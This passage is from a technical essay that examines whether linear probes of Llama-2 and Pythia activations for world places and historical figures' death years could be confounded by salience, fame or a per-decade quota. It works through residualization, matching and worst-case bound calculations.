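| GloVe | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.34 / 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| fastText | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.43 / 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.59 / 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Every kind of vector scored lower on the items without a Wikipedia vector, but having one is only a rough proxy for prominence. Wikipedia2Vec learns an article's vector from the links to it and the words around them, so articles with few incoming links are probably more likely to lack one. An item can also lack a vector for reasons that have little to do with fame. The embedding dates from April 2018, so it omits articles written later. Barenholtz matched places by name, so a change of title could break the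 match. Places whose names are hard to match may also be hard to locate, for instance because several towns share the name. Having a vector is also a yes-or-no measure, so it doesn't distinguish Napoleon from less famous people who have one.

For the historical figures, the drop in R² is also misleading, because the same errors give a lower R² when the true values vary less. The death years have a standard deviation of 482 years for figures with a vector and 396 for those without. The typical error in years is the standard deviation multiplied by √(1 − R²). If the test figures have the same standard deviations, the typical error for Llama-2-7B rises only from 204 years for figures with a vector to 224 for those without. For Pythia-2.8B it is 250 in both groups, and for GloVe it falls from 330 to 307.

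Barenholtz notes that the narrower range of dates accounts for part of the difference. By this calculation, it accounts for the whole difference in every case except Llama-2-7B. But comparing errors in years may favour the people without a vector. Their narrower range suggests that fewer of them lived very long ago, and a probe whose predictions stay close to the average date makes its largest errors on people far from that date.

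Barenholtz gives no standard deviations for the places, so the same calculation can't be repeated for them. Llama-2-7B's latitude score could drop from 0.89 to 0.70 with no change in the errors only if the standard deviation of latitude were 1.65 times as large among places with a vector as among those without. The ratio for death years was 1.22, so most of the drop for places probably reflects larger errors.

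He also notes that R² drops by similar amounts for all the kinds of vectors. But the proportional increase in the variance in latitude that the probes leave unexplained differs widely. For GloVe it rises by about a quarter, from 0.52 to 0.66, while for Llama-2-7B it nearly triples, from 0.11 to 0.30. As with the Gini coefficient in the Pythia models, the more accurate model has the larger relative gap.

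### What an average over popular items conceals

About nine in ten of the test places have a Wikipedia vector, so they largely determine the overall score. If Llama-2-7B's R² for latitude fell to 0 on the remaining tenth, the score for all the places would still be about 0.8. *ListQA* (2026), a test of how well language models recall lists of facts, has the same weakness. 78% of its questions are about North America, so poor results on Africa and Asia barely affect the average.

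Breaking results down by region would reveal some of these gaps, but region is an imperfect proxy for coverage. *TiEBe* (2025) found that language models recalled notable events better for richer countries. *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025), which asked models questions combining times and places, found no clear bias toward any region but found that familiarity affected accuracy. It measured familiarity by how well a model could predict the sentence "I live in" followed by the city and country. Llama 3 answered 54% of questions correctly when both cities were familiar and 30% when both were very unfamiliar. This measure does not depend on how often a city is mentioned alone, since long or oddly spelled names are also hard to predict.

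Even the places without a Wikipedia vector are fairly well known, because Gurnee and Tegmark left out places with few page views. Barenholtz's comparison also excludes the 15% of place names that contain no word in GloVe's 400,000-word vocabulary. Those names are probably among the rarest in English text, so an R² of 0.70 may overstate how accurately Llama-2-7B locates the most obscure towns on the list.

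## World places in Llama-2: what residualization can show

Gurnee and Tegmark's map of the world is far more accurate than the newspaper maps, so salience can explain less of it. They did not correct the map for mention frequency or population, but their published scores limit how much such a correction could change the result. That limit is too loose to answer finer questions, such as whether the activations order places correctly within a country. To answer those, researchers would have to remove salience from the activations and refit the probe.

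### The places and the probe

Gurnee and Tegmark took names and coordinates from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. They searched for populated places, natural features and structures such as railway stations, and kept those whose English Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 page views from 2018 to 2020. This left 39,585 places, including Los Angeles, the Caspian Sea and St. Peter's Basilica.

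They gave each name to Llama-2 and fitted a separate probe for every layer. The probe is a ridge regression, which chooses the weights W that minimize

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

A contains one row of activations for each place, and Y contains the places' latitudes and longitudes. The first term is the sum of the squared errors. The second term penalizes large weights, with strength λ. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leaving out each training place in turn and checking how well a probe fitted to the rest predicted its location.

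The linear probes' R² rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. At 60% of the model's depth, it was 0.881 for the Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters, 0.896 for the one with 13 billion and 0.911 for the one with 70 billion. Small neural networks scored at most 0.02 higher.

### What the page-view filter does

Five thousand views in three years is fewer than five a day, so many places on the list are not famous. If the most popular article had 5 million views, prominence would still vary a thousandfold. But the filter removes the most obscure places, and narrowing a variable's range usually weakens its correlations. If log page views had a correlation of 0.4 with latitude among all the places in the world, and the filter halved the standard deviation of log page views, the correlation on the list would be about 0.21.

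The filter also turns some differences in prominence into differences in the number of places. If British villages have about 6,000 views each and Bolivian villages about 600, the British villages stay on the list, but only Bolivia's cities and landmarks do. The list then contains many more British places, but the average Bolivian place on it may be as prominent as the average British one. A probe still learns more about Britain because it has more British examples, but prominence does little to help it tell the two countries apart.

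### Checks that do not address salience

The paper and its appendices report no control for mention frequency, page views or population. Gurnee and Tegmark had some of the data for such controls, since they needed page views to apply the filter. They also collected the populations of cities, counties and zip codes for a separate list of 29,997 US places, and used these figures to exclude the smallest places.

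"Language Models Represent Space and Time" tested whether the probe could locate places in a country left out of its training data. The test used proximity error, which for each place is the share of other places whose predictions fall closer to its true location than its own prediction does. Random predictions would score 0.5. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average error was 0.071 with the country in the training data and 0.170 without it. The probe therefore learned something that applies to new countries, but salience could be part of it, because a probe that had learned to put frequently mentioned places farther north would do the same in a new country.

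Leaving one type of place out of training at a time raised the error from 0.120 to 0.151. This tests for a different confound, in which the probe uses a place's type to guess its location. For example, Britain has so many of the list's railway stations that a probe could learn to pull all stations toward Britain. A probe trained without stations cannot learn this, and the small increase in error suggests that such shortcuts matter little for most types of place.

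### The worst case for the world map

The worst-case bound from the newspaper maps also works here. Squaring it gives a share of variance instead of a correlation:

lowest remaining share = (R² − s) / (1 − s)

Here s is the share of the variance in the coordinates that salience explains. If s is 0.3 and R² is 0.881, the result is 0.581/0.7, or 0.83. The probe would still account for at least 83% of the variance that salience leaves unexplained. (The exact formula uses the squared correlation between predictions and coordinates, which cannot be lower than R², so using R² makes the bound slightly more pessimistic.)

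The table shows the bound applied to three of Gurnee and Tegmark's lists. The first number in each cell is for the 7-billion-parameter model and the second is for the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Places | R² | Lowest share if s is 0.1 | Lowest share if s is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.87 / 0.90 | 0.83 / 0.87 |
| United States | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.78 / 0.85 | 0.71 / 0.81 |
| New York City | 0.22 / 0.36 | 0.13 / 0.29 | 0 / 0.08 |

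The true value of s for these places is unknown. To explain 30% of the variance, salience would need a correlation of 0.55 with the coordinates, whereas log mentions in the Wall Street Journal had a correlation of 0.33 with longitude. To explain the whole world map, salience would need a correlation of 0.94. Someone could then almost locate a place just from how often writers mention it, so salience alone cannot have produced the world map. The New York City scores are low enough that a moderate effect of salience could account for most of them.

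Spelling predicts the coordinates much better than salience is likely to. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained simple models on every sequence of two to four characters in each place's name. With no other information about the places, these models reached an R² of 0.61 on the world list. Some names indicate the location directly. About a quarter of the places originally had a state or province after the name, which Gurnee and Tegmark moved to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County".

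Garg compared the probes with spelling using the same formula as the worst-case bound, with s set to 0.61. The smallest Llama-2 model still accounted for 70% of the variance that spelling left unexplained, and the largest for 77%. In New York City, spelling alone scored 0.33. The smallest model's probe scored lower, and the largest model's scored 0.36, a difference within the margin of error.

Salience and spelling could also act together. If salience explained another 10% of the variance in the world coordinates, s would be 0.71, and the lowest remaining share for the smallest model would be 0.59.

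### How residualization works

The bound assumes the least favourable relationship between the probe's predictions and salience. Residualization tests the actual relationship by subtracting the part of the activations that salience predicts and then fitting a new probe to what remains.

To correct for mention frequency, the researcher fits a straight line that predicts each of the 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B's activations from the logarithm of a place's mentions. For example, the line for one number might be 0.5 plus 0.2 times the base-10 logarithm of the mentions. For a city with 1,000 mentions, this line predicts 1.1. If the actual value is 1.4, the corrected value is the remainder, 0.3. For a village with 10 mentions and an actual value of 1.0, the line predicts 0.7, so the corrected value is also 0.3. The correction makes the two places equal on this number because they differed only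 as much as their mention frequencies predicted.

For all places and all the numbers at once, the formula is

corrected A = A − CB

Each row of C contains one place's log mention frequency and a 1 for the intercept, and B contains the slopes and intercepts. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) uses the same method to remove differences between scanning sessions, and *Family lexicon* uses it to remove the effect of a name's length from brain responses to familiar people and places.

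Both studies estimate B from the training items only, then apply it to the training and test items. Snoek and colleagues showed why this matters when they predicted people's sex from brain scans while controlling for brain size. When they fitted the correction to all the scans, prediction accuracy was biased downward, sometimes to below chance. Fitting the correction only to the training scans removed the bias.

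Fitting the correction to the whole dataset can bias a probe's test results. The correction makes the overall correlation with the confound exactly zero, so if a small positive correlation remains by chance among the training items, the test items must have a negative one. A probe that learns the positive correlation will then make errors on the test items. With nearly 40,000 places and one confound, this bias should be tiny, but it could matter in a study of a hundred cities.

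### Correcting activations or coordinates

A researcher could instead subtract the effect of salience from the coordinates, or from both the activations and the coordinates. Each option is suited to a different question. *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI* compares such combinations for brain data.

If only the activations are corrected, the new probe must predict the true coordinates without access to mention frequency. This lowers its maximum R², because it can no longer explain the share of the variance, s, that frequency predicts. In ordinary regression, if s is 0.3, the maximum is 0.7. A probe whose R² dropped from 0.88 to 0.65 would still account for 93% of the variance it could explain, so the drop would be less serious than it might look. Correcting the coordinates as well gives this percentage directly.

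Correcting only the coordinates can be misleading. Suppose latitude rises on average by 5 degrees with every tenfold increase in mentions. Two towns at 50 degrees north, one with 1,000 mentions and the other with 10, would then have corrected latitudes 10 degrees apart. To predict these values accurately, a probe would have to use information about mention frequency in the activations, which the correction was supposed to make useless.

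By the same arithmetic, correcting the activations can lower R² by at most s, apart from small effects of the ridge penalty and of testing on new places. If log mention frequency explains 5% of the variance in the coordinates, R² can fall from 0.88 to no lower than about 0.83. Researchers can therefore find the largest possible drop before correcting the activations, by predicting the coordinates from log mention frequency alone.

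### Where residualization fails

Subtracting a straight-line fit, like partial correlation, leaves any curved effect of salience in place. *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI* reduces this problem for age by also removing the effect of age squared. Researchers could do the same for mention frequency, or divide the places into ten frequency groups and subtract each group's average.

Correcting for a confound can also add information about it that a nonlinear probe can use, as *Confound-leakage* (2022) describes. For example, a number might be 1 for a few famous places and 0 for all others. The line fitted to it against mention frequency slopes upward, so the correction subtracts more from frequently mentioned places. Among the places that started at 0, mention frequency can then be read exactly from the corrected values. A neural network can use this by treating the two groups separately,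 but a linear probe cannot, because the places that started at 1 bring the overall correlation back to zero. Linear probes are therefore the safer choice after a correction, and they lose little accuracy, since neural networks added at most 0.02 to the R² of the world map.

Inaccurate counts are probably a bigger problem. Suppose a probe detects only salience, which correlates at 0.5 with latitude, and half the variance in the log counts is error. After the researcher controls for those counts, the probe's predictions still correlate at 0.38 with latitude. With almost 8,000 test places, even a correlation of 0.03 is statistically significant, so the probe would appear to pass the test easily. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) show in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* that such false conclusions are most common in large samples with moderately reliable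 measurements. In some of their cases, the error rate approaches 100%.

Mentions of world places are hard to count accurately. The exact phrase "Iowa's Dallas County" hardly ever occurs, while a count for "Dallas County" would combine counties in several states. Page views avoid the problem of shared names, but they measure how much people read about a place, not how much text about it was in the model's training data.

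The correction can also remove real information about location, as with the British and Bolivian towns, but the limit on the drop in R² applies to this loss too.

### Static vectors and article vectors

Barenholtz used residualization to compare the activations with static embeddings. He first trained probes on averaged word vectors for the same world list. These probes reached an R² of 0.50 with GloVe, 0.56 with Word2Vec and 0.59 with fastText, compared with 0.88 for Llama-2-7B. Averaged vectors cannot distinguish places that share a name, so he also tested Wikipedia2Vec's article vectors. The table covers only places with an article vector. Paired values are for latitude and longitude.

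| Vectors | R² | Within-country correlation | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, words averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

Pythia's median error is half that of the article vectors, but their R² values match. Because R² depends on squared errors, Pythia must make more very large errors than the article vectors do.

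Static vectors also encode word frequency, so they don't control for salience, and the article vectors may reflect how many links each place has. The comparison shows how much word associations can recover without a language model, but salience could contribute to both sets of results.

Barenholtz residualized the activations by predicting them from the static vectors and subtracting the prediction. This removed a third or less of their variance but lowered Llama-2-7B's R² from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the embedding and the coordinate.

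Removing that much variance might harm any probe, so he ran two comparisons. In one, he removed random directions from the activations until they had lost the same amount of variance. In the other, he repeated the original procedure with the static vectors assigned to the wrong places, to check whether the regression itself caused the drop. R² barely changed in either case, so the loss came from information that the static vectors and the activations share about particular places. Some of that information may be mention frequency, but these comparisons cannot separate it from geography.

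### Removing country

Barenholtz suspected that most of the shared information was which country each place is in. Gurnee and Tegmark had raised a similar concern about their own map. If the activations contain a separate signal for each country, a probe can build a map by assigning each signal its country's latitude and longitude, even if the model does not represent distance or direction.

To remove the effect of country, Barenholtz gave each country a column in C, with a 1 for places in that country and a 0 for all others. The regression then predicts roughly the average activation for each country, and subtracting it leaves only how a place differs from others in the same country. This removed between a fifth and a quarter of the variance in the activations. He then fitted new probes, with the following results for Llama-2-7B.

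| Removed from the activations | R² (latitude / longitude) | Within-country correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 |
| Country | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.53 |
| Country and static vectors | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.46 / 0.39 |
| Country and random directions | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.54 / 0.52 |

The near-zero R² is expected, because only 4% of the variance in latitude and 3% of the variance in longitude is within countries. With within-country correlations of 0.55 and 0.53, the expected R² is 0.55² × 0.04 for latitude and 0.53² × 0.03 for longitude, or about 0.01 for each.

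The within-country correlation rises because the new probe has a different task. The original probe reduces its total error mainly by telling countries apart, and the signals that do this can misplace individual towns. For example, the probe might shift its estimate for Newcastle in England toward Newcastle in Australia. Once the country averages are removed, signals that only distinguish countries no longer help, so the new probe relies on signals that order places within countries. Those signals were already in the activations, but the original probe made little use of them. Its predictions within countries were mostly noise. When Barenholtz replaced each one with the average prediction for the place's true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

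In the last two rows of the table, removing what the static vectors add beyond country lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing random directions with the same variance hardly changed them. Word associations therefore contain some within-country geography, but most of the within-country geography in the activations remained after the linear effect of those associations was removed. Barenholtz reports no random comparison for the removal of country itself.

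### What is left for salience to explain

Barenholtz did not control for mention frequency, but he subtracted each country's average activation, which removes the effect of any difference in average coverage between countries. The correlations of 0.55 and 0.53 therefore cannot come from English text covering Britain more than Bolivia. They could still reflect differences in coverage within countries, such as those between a capital and a village.

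The worst-case bound shows how large those differences would have to be. The left column gives an assumed within-country correlation between salience and the coordinate, and the other columns give the lowest correlation that could remain after controlling for salience.

| Salience and coordinate | Original probe, latitude | Original probe, longitude | New probe, latitude | New probe, longitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
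| 0 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0 or lower | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Salience could entirely explain the original probe's ability to order places from west to east within a country if the assumed correlation were only 0.23. For salience to entirely explain the new probe's ability, the correlation would have to be at least 0.53.

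A linear probe gives mention frequency the same weight everywhere, so it can use frequency only if famous places tend to lie toward the same side of their countries. London and Sydney are in the south of their countries but New York is in the north, so the effects on latitude may partly cancel out. All three are in the east, so frequency may affect longitude more, especially since so many of the places are in English-speaking countries.

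### The same procedure with mention frequency

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have removed log mention frequency or population from a language model's activations and then fitted a new coordinate probe. Barenholtz's procedure would need only one change to do this for mention frequency: the matrix C would have a single column for log mention frequency instead of one column for each country.

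Pythia would be a better model for this than Llama-2 because its training text is public, so researchers could count how often each place is mentioned in it. They would first confirm that the original activations encode log mention frequency by predicting it from them. After removing it, they would check that neither a linear probe nor a neural network could still predict it. They would then fit a new coordinate probe and report both its R² and its within-country correlation.

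Barenholtz's random comparison would help little here, because removing one random direction out of thousands should have no visible effect. Shuffling the mention frequencies among places in the same country would be more informative, because it preserves each country's average coverage but gives each place the wrong frequency. If the shuffled frequencies lowered R² as much as the real ones, the loss would come from differences between countries, which could reflect either salience or geography. If the real frequencies lowered it more, the frequencies of individual places would account for the difference.

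To test the order of places within countries, researchers could remove country and mention frequency together. If the correlations stayed near the 0.47 and 0.49 that Barenholtz reports for Pythia-2.8B after removing country, mention frequency would explain little of the geography within countries, provided the counts were reasonably accurate. If they fell a lot, salience or real location could be responsible, since the best-known places often lie in a particular part of a country.

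Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used a different method to study vectors from newer commercial models, including ones from OpenAI and Google, whose internal activations are not available. They chose examples from the two ends of a scale, subtracted one group's vectors from the other's to obtain an axis, and ranked other items along it. For latitude, if the northern examples were famous cities and the southern ones obscure towns, the axis would partly measure fame. Choosing pairs of equally well-known places would reduce this problem without access to the model's activations.

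*GPSBench* (2026) tested 14 models by asking them to match coordinates to places, instead of probing their activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct for 96.5% of countries but 23% of cities, and GPT-5.1 was correct for 81.1% of countries but 12.9% of cities. Cities are harder partly because there are many more of them. But the results suggest that these models, too, contain much more information about a location's country than about its position within that country.

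## Historical figures and the dating of the famous: what matched subsets can show

Gurnee and Tegmark's timeline covers 37,539 historical figures, including Cleopatra, Dante and Carl Sagan. A linear probe predicted each person's year of death with an R² of 0.785 for the Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters, 0.804 for the 13-billion model and 0.835 for the 70-billion model. Fame may have contributed to these scores through the choice of people, because the list has a quota for each decade.

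### A quota of 350 people per decade

Gurnee and Tegmark applied their quota of 350 people per decade to a dataset of 1.22 million notable people. Barenholtz's counts for the released data show roughly when the quota began to exclude people. He divided the people whose names GloVe covers, about 97% of the list, into five groups of similar size by year of death. The last column is calculated from his counts.

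| Year of death | People | People per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 935 BC to 1150 | 6,861 | 33 |
| 1151 to 1385 | 7,334 | 312 |
| 1386 to 1599 | 7,426 | 347 |
| 1600 to 1814 | 7,456 | 347 |
| 1815 to 2021 | 7,507 | 363 |

From the late fourteenth century on, nearly every decade reaches its quota. The last group averages slightly more than 350 people per decade, probably because the 2020s got a full quota for only two years of deaths. Gurnee and Tegmark give 2000 as the last year, but the released data evidently continue to 2021. Before 1150, the average decade has only 33 people, so the quota can rarely have excluded anyone.

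The proxy for fame was the Wikidata index number, which Wikidata assigns to entries in order of creation. *A cross-verified database of notable people, 3500BC-2018AD* (Laouenan, Bhargava and colleagues, 2022) gives Martin Luther's number as 9,554, and *The disambiguation of people names in biological collections* gives 20,856,036 for Josephine Tilden, a botanist who studied algae. A low number means only that someone created the entry early, which probably happened more often for people who already had Wikipedia articles.

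### How a quota can link fame to date

The effect of a quota is easiest to see in an invented example where Gurnee and Tegmark ranked people by page views and fame is unrelated to date in the full records. In every decade, one person in ten has at least 10,000 views a year, and one in a hundred has at least 100,000. Only the number of people on record changes from decade to decade.

| Decade of death | People on record | People kept | Views needed to get in |
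|---|---|---|---|
| 950s | 40 | 40 | None |
| 1390s | 350 | 350 | None |
| 1690s | 3,500 | 350 | 10,000 |
| 1890s | 35,000 | 350 | 100,000 |

The 350 most-viewed people who died in the 1690s are a tenth of those on record for that decade, so the cutoff is 10,000 views. For the 1890s, 350 is a hundredth of those on record, and the cutoff is 100,000. Anyone kept who has 2,000 views must have died in the 950s or the 1390s. Of the people kept who have at least 100,000 views, 350 died in the 1890s, about 35 in the 1690s and three or four in the 1390s.

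The quota has therefore linked fame to date, even though the two are unrelated in the full records. A probe that could read only fame would date obscure people early and famous people late, and it would often be roughly right. It would also do well on the people in the test set, because the same quota selected them.

Ranking by Wikidata number weakens this link. The quota then excludes people whose entries were created late, and it selects for fame only to the extent that famous people's entries were created early. Nobody has reported how closely the Wikidata numbers on this list correlate with page views, so the size of the effect is unknown.

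### How prominence varies with era

The number of people on record rises steeply with date. Laouenan and colleagues combined seven language editions of Wikipedia with Wikidata to build a database of 2.29 million notable people. It includes about one in 250,000 of the people alive in antiquity and one in 3,000 of those alive in 1950. With world populations of roughly 200 million and 2.5 billion, that is about 800 people alive at one time in antiquity and more than 800,000 in 1950.

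If the notable people alive in 1950 died at an even rate over 60 years, about 140,000 would die each decade, and a quota of 350 would include one in 400 of them. Gurnee and Tegmark's source has about half as many people, so the proportion may be closer to one in 200. In antiquity, fewer than 350 notable people would die in a typical decade, so the quota would include all of them.

These numbers do not show whether the average person on record becomes more or less famous over time. Laouenan and colleagues rank people by page views, article length and other measures, but they decline to compare people from different centuries because such comparisons tend to favour those born recently. Forgetting could have the opposite effect. If every era had produced the same share of famous people, their counts would imply that 15.2% are forgotten each century, or 56% after 500 years and 81% after a thousand.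 The ancient people still on record would then be the best remembered of a much larger group, and probably more famous on average than recent people on record.

The most famous people of each era fit this second account better. Yu, Ronen and colleagues (2016), in *Pantheon 1.0, a manually verified dataset of globally famous biographies*, counted how many language editions of Wikipedia had an article about each person. The table shows the first and tenth person in each period, by date of birth.

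| Born | Most editions | Tenth-most editions |
|---|---|---|
| Before 500 | 214 (Jesus) | 128 (Julius Caesar) |
| 500–1199 | 150 (Muhammad) | 86 (Omar Khayyám) |
| 1200–1499 | 174 (Leonardo da Vinci) | 112 (Albrecht Dürer) |
| 1500–1749 | 191 (Isaac Newton) | 123 (Carl Linnaeus) |
| 1750–1849 | 177 (Mozart) | 117 (Friedrich Nietzsche) |
| 1850–1899 | 169 (Adolf Hitler) | 134 (Joseph Stalin) |
| 1900–1950 | 157 (Hebe Camargo) | 121 (Neil Armstrong) |

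The top tens from antiquity and the twentieth century are about equally famous. If fame had the same distribution in every era, as in the invented example, the twentieth century's top ten would be much more famous, because far more people are on record from that period. However, little can be inferred from ten people per period about the thousands of lesser figures on Gurnee and Tegmark's list, and the periods differ greatly in length. The number of editions is also an unreliable measure of fame for some individuals. Hebe Camargo, a Brazilian television presenter, has articles in more languages than Marilyn Monroe.

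The lowest values belong to people born between 500 and 1199. If the rest of the list follows the same pattern, fame falls from antiquity to the Middle Ages and then rises again. The quota should make the rise steeper by removing the lesser-known people of recent centuries while keeping nearly all the minor figures of the early Middle Ages. Subtracting a straight-line effect of fame would only partly remove such a curve.

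### Matching people of equal fame

Matching avoids this problem by comparing people from different eras who are about equally famous. The researcher takes the logarithm of each person's page views and divides the range into bins. Within each bin, the researcher keeps the same number of people from every era, chosen at random, and then trains and tests a new probe on the people who remain.

In another invented example, 1,000 people died in the year 1000 and another 1,000 died in 1800.

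| Page views per year | Died in 1000 | Died in 1800 | Kept from each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 600 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 300 | 400 | 300 |
| Over 10,000 | 100 | 500 | 100 |

Before matching, fame alone predicts year of death moderately well. A probe given only each person's fame bin would do best by predicting that bin's average year of death, which is 1114 for the lowest bin, 1457 for the middle and 1667 for the highest. These predictions have an R² of 0.32. After matching, every bin contains equal numbers of people from the two years, so the best prediction from fame is 1400 for everyone, and R² is 0.

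The new probe is necessary because the old one would still rely on fame. If the researcher tested the old predictions (1114, 1457 and 1667) on the matched people, R² would be −0.20, which is worse than guessing the mean. A probe that combined fame with real evidence of date would also lose accuracy for this reason, so the test would exaggerate how much it depended on fame. Training on matched people removes the benefit of using fame, so the new probe can give more weight to other signals.

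Unlike residualization, matching leaves the activations unchanged, so it cannot remove real evidence of date from them. Any information about fame also remains, but it no longer helps to predict the era.

### Choosing a measure of fame

The database of Laouenan and colleagues gives dates of death and average yearly page views from 2015 to 2018, which is most of what a researcher would need to match Gurnee and Tegmark's historical figures. The main task would be to link the two lists through their Wikidata identifiers.

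Page views reflect how well people know a historical figure. Macedo, Oyarzun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cultural proximity reveals a local premium in collective memory*, using an online quiz in which 41,070 players answered multiple-choice questions about famous people. They calculated two measures from page views. One is the popularity of a person's article in the language where it ranks highest, and the other is the number of languages in which the person gets more than the expected share of views. Players were more likely to answer correctly about people who scored higher on either measure.

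The language in which page views are counted matters too. Macedo and colleagues compare Johnny Unitas, an American football player, with the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. Unitas's article gets more than 80% of its views in English, while Ostrom's gets 55% to 65%. Because Llama-2 learned mostly from English text, English page views are probably a better measure of fame for studying its activations than the all-language total in the database of Laouenan and colleagues.

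Some measures of fame would make matching misleading because they include a person's date. Yu and colleagues' Historical Popularity Index combines page views and language editions with the base-4 logarithm of the years since the person's birth. Aristotle scores 31.99 and Che Guevara 29.16, but 2.4 of the 2.8 points between them come from Aristotle's earlier birth. Matching people on this index would pair ancient figures with recent ones who get more attention, so fame would still differ between the eras.

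Page views also change for reasons that have little to do with how much text about a person a model has learned from. Macedo and colleagues found that a death brings an intense but short surge of attention in the places where the person is best known. The released list includes people who died as late as 2021, so some page-view counts may mainly reflect news of a death. The researcher could leave out the people who died most recently or use each person's median monthly views instead of the total.

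### What matching costs

The most obvious drawback of matching is that it discards people. The invented example keeps 1,000 of 2,000, and the loss grows quickly with more eras or narrower bins, because the era with the fewest people in a bin limits how many can be kept from every other era. If a researcher used five eras and a bin held only 20 people from the earliest, the matched subset could include at most 100 people from that bin, 20 from each era.

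Wide bins and long eras keep more people in the matched subset but match them less closely. Within the bin from 1,000 to 10,000 views, the medieval people might average 2,000 views and the modern ones 8,000, so fame would still partly predict date. Similarly, the earliest of Barenholtz's five groups covers more than 2,000 years, and matching it as a whole against the other groups would not remove any link between fame and date within it.

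Matching can also narrow the range of dates, for instance if the researcher has to leave out antiquity because it has too few people. R² would then drop even if the errors stayed the same size, as with the figures that lack a Wikipedia2Vec vector.

A comparison set controls for both the smaller number of people and the change in dates. The researcher draws another sample with as many people from each era as the matched set, ignoring fame, so the spread of dates is nearly the same. If a probe trained on this sample scores 0.75 and the probe on the matched set scores 0.74, fame made almost no difference, even if the full list gave 0.82. Repeating the draw many times would show how much the scores vary by chance.

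Matching tends to keep unusual people, and no comparison set can correct for that. Because of the quota, the list has few lesser-known people from recent decades, so those in the low bins would be people who got in by accident, such as a minor footballer whose Wikidata entry was created early. Laouenan and colleagues show that religious and military figures were prominent among notable people until the early fifteenth century, while sport became the largest category after 1950. If the recent people in the low bins were mostly footballers and the medieval ones mostly bishops, a probe could easily date them by occupation, and its score would stay high without being evidence about better-known people.

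Temporary attention can also make page views a poor basis for matching. A television series might briefly give an obscure medieval king as many page views as a well-known modern politician. Matching would pair the two, although the model's training text probably contains much more about the politician. If less has generally been written about medieval people, such cases will be more common among those who match modern people on page views, and the matched groups will still differ in coverage. Averaging views over many years would reduce this difference.

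### What fame could explain in the published results

Neither Gurnee and Tegmark nor Barenholtz reports a fame-matched analysis of the historical figures. The published scores can still show which findings fame could plausibly explain, because fame would have to be much more closely linked to date to produce some of the scores than others.

Probes on averaged word vectors predicted historical figures' year of death with an R² of 0.42 for Word2Vec, 0.50 for GloVe and 0.57 for fastText. For the figures that have an article vector in Wikipedia2Vec, probes reached 0.80 on those vectors and 0.82 on Llama-2-7B.

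Such high scores do not require precise dates. Barenholtz calculated that knowing only whether someone died before 500, between 500 and 1400, or after 1400 would give an R² of 0.80. Differences between centuries account for 99.6% of the variance in the year of death. The median error of the Llama-2-7B probe was about 100 years, so it often misses the right century.

Fame alone would need a correlation of 0.89 with the year of death to produce an R² of 0.80. Even a correlation of 0.4 seems high, given how famous many ancient people are. At 0.4, fame would account for only 16% of the variance, and by the worst-case bound Llama-2-7B's activations would still explain at least 74% of the rest. Fame could have improved the scores somewhat, but it is very unlikely to be the main reason for them.

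The averaged word vectors leave more room for a confound because their R² is lower. For GloVe, the same assumption leaves at least 40% of the remaining variance. But the most likely confound here is the frequency of the words in a name, which may not track the person's fame. An obscure man called John Smith has a name made of two very common words, while a well-known Byzantine emperor may have a name that rarely occurs in modern text. If ancient names generally consist of rarer words, GloVe's frequency signal could help to date people, and removing it would require matching them on word frequency as well as page views.

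Names also carry information about era that is unrelated to fame. Someone called Gaius is more likely to have been a Roman than a nineteenth-century politician. FastText learns from pieces of words as well as whole words, which may be one reason it did best of the three. Matching on fame would not remove the information in names, so a good score on a matched set would not show that the vectors contain facts about a person's life.

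However, fame could explain all of the order within centuries. Barenholtz's within-century correlations are at most 0.14, and the correlation for Llama-2-7B's activations is 0.12. A correlation of the same size between fame and year of death within each century would be enough to produce these. The quota could easily create one, because the number of people on record grows from decade to decade, making the requirements stricter in each later decade of a century.

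Removing century from the activations and fitting a new probe made little difference for historical figures, whereas Barenholtz found a large improvement for places after removing country.

| Removed from the activations | Within-century correlation, Pythia-2.8B | Within-century correlation, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Century | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Century and static vectors | 0.00 | 0.03 |
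| Century and random directions | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The weak order within centuries almost disappears once the static vectors' contribution is also removed. This shows that static vectors and activations share the signal that produces it. That signal could be fame, since static vectors encode word frequency, or words that writers associate with a particular generation.

### Why leaving out a century does not rule out fame

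Gurnee and Tegmark also tested whether their probe could date people from a century that was missing from its training data. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average proximity error rose only from 0.129 to 0.133 when they left the century out, a much smaller increase than when they left out a country on the world map.

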